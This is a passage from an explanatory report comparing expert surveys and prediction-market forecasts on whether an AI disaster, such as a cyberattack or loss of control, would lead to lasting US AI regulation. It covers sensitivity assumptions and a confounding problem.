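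Forecasters consider cyberattacks, for which the estimates are lowest, among the most likely AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

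### Which assumption matters most

The estimates depend more on what counts as a restriction than on any other assumption. The table varies one assumption at a time and shows the effect on the American estimate for a loss of control, which is 26 per cent before rounding.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a restriction | 10%, if only a general ban or licence counts | 60%, if any binding duty counts |
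| Chance that a law passes | 13%, if it is 20% | 39%, if it is 60% |
| Chance that the law lasts | 18%, if it is 45% | 34%, if it is 85% |

In the first row, a general ban or licence has an assumed 15 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 65 per cent chance of lasting. For any binding duty, including audits and incident reports, the figures are 75 and 80 per cent. The gun data show a similar gap, from 10 per cent for a large prohibition to 48 per cent for any lasting change. People who disagree about whether a disaster would lead to lasting regulation may therefore agree about the politics but have different laws in mind.

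### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about whether an AI law will pass, without assuming a disaster. Two of these questions, Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, have closed. Those still open on Manifold, where people bet play money, include *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* and *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a similar question from Kalshi, where people bet real money.

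| Source | Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Licences to train large models in the US or California before 2026 | October 2024 | 10% | Did not happen |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Binding federal AI law before 2026 | Close of question | 1% | Did not happen |
| Manifold | Congress restricts models above a certain size by January 2027 | October 2025 | 13% | Open |
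| Manifold | Congress overrides state AI laws by January 2027 | November 2025 | 38% | Open |
| Solflare | Federal law restricting products based on language models in 2026 | March 2026 | 32% | Open |
| Manifold | New federal safety requirement, by law or order, in 2026 | May 2026 | 26%, down from 37% in January | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system by 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% | Open |

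The Kalshi figure looks high beside the estimates above, but even a law that banned using chatbots for a single purpose would count. Some of the Manifold questions had very few traders, so their prices are weak evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 50 per cent is also higher than every estimate in the scenario table, even though its question doesn't assume a disaster. The question is much easier to satisfy because it requires only one government to restrict one model, under any legal power and for any length of time. The American controls on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed and would not have counted, since both models were already public. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the European Commission's new powers over AI models. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

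A workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, addressed more directly what a disaster would change. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reports that participants saw a 10 per cent chance of American limits on computing power for training by 2025, rising to 30 per cent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. The second figure is close to the 25 and 40 per cent used above for passing an American law after the two deadly disasters. But only five or six people answered each question on average, and an event could count as a catastrophe if it drew a public statement of concern from one senior official in any of five major powers. Participants gave only a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on the transparency of large training runs by 2030.

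The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, and more than 70 per cent called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. This result does not show how often such an accident would lead to a law. Only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

Forecasts of what would follow a disaster can also mislead because something else may cause both the disaster and the law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains this problem with an example about elections and the economy. Suppose legislators would restrict AI in 30 per cent of futures with very powerful AI and 10 per cent of other futures, whether or not a disaster happened. If disasters happened in all of the first group and none of the second, a law would be three times as likely in futures with a disaster, even though the disaster had no effect on it. The estimates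 in the scenario table have the same limitation, because they include laws that would have passed anyway.
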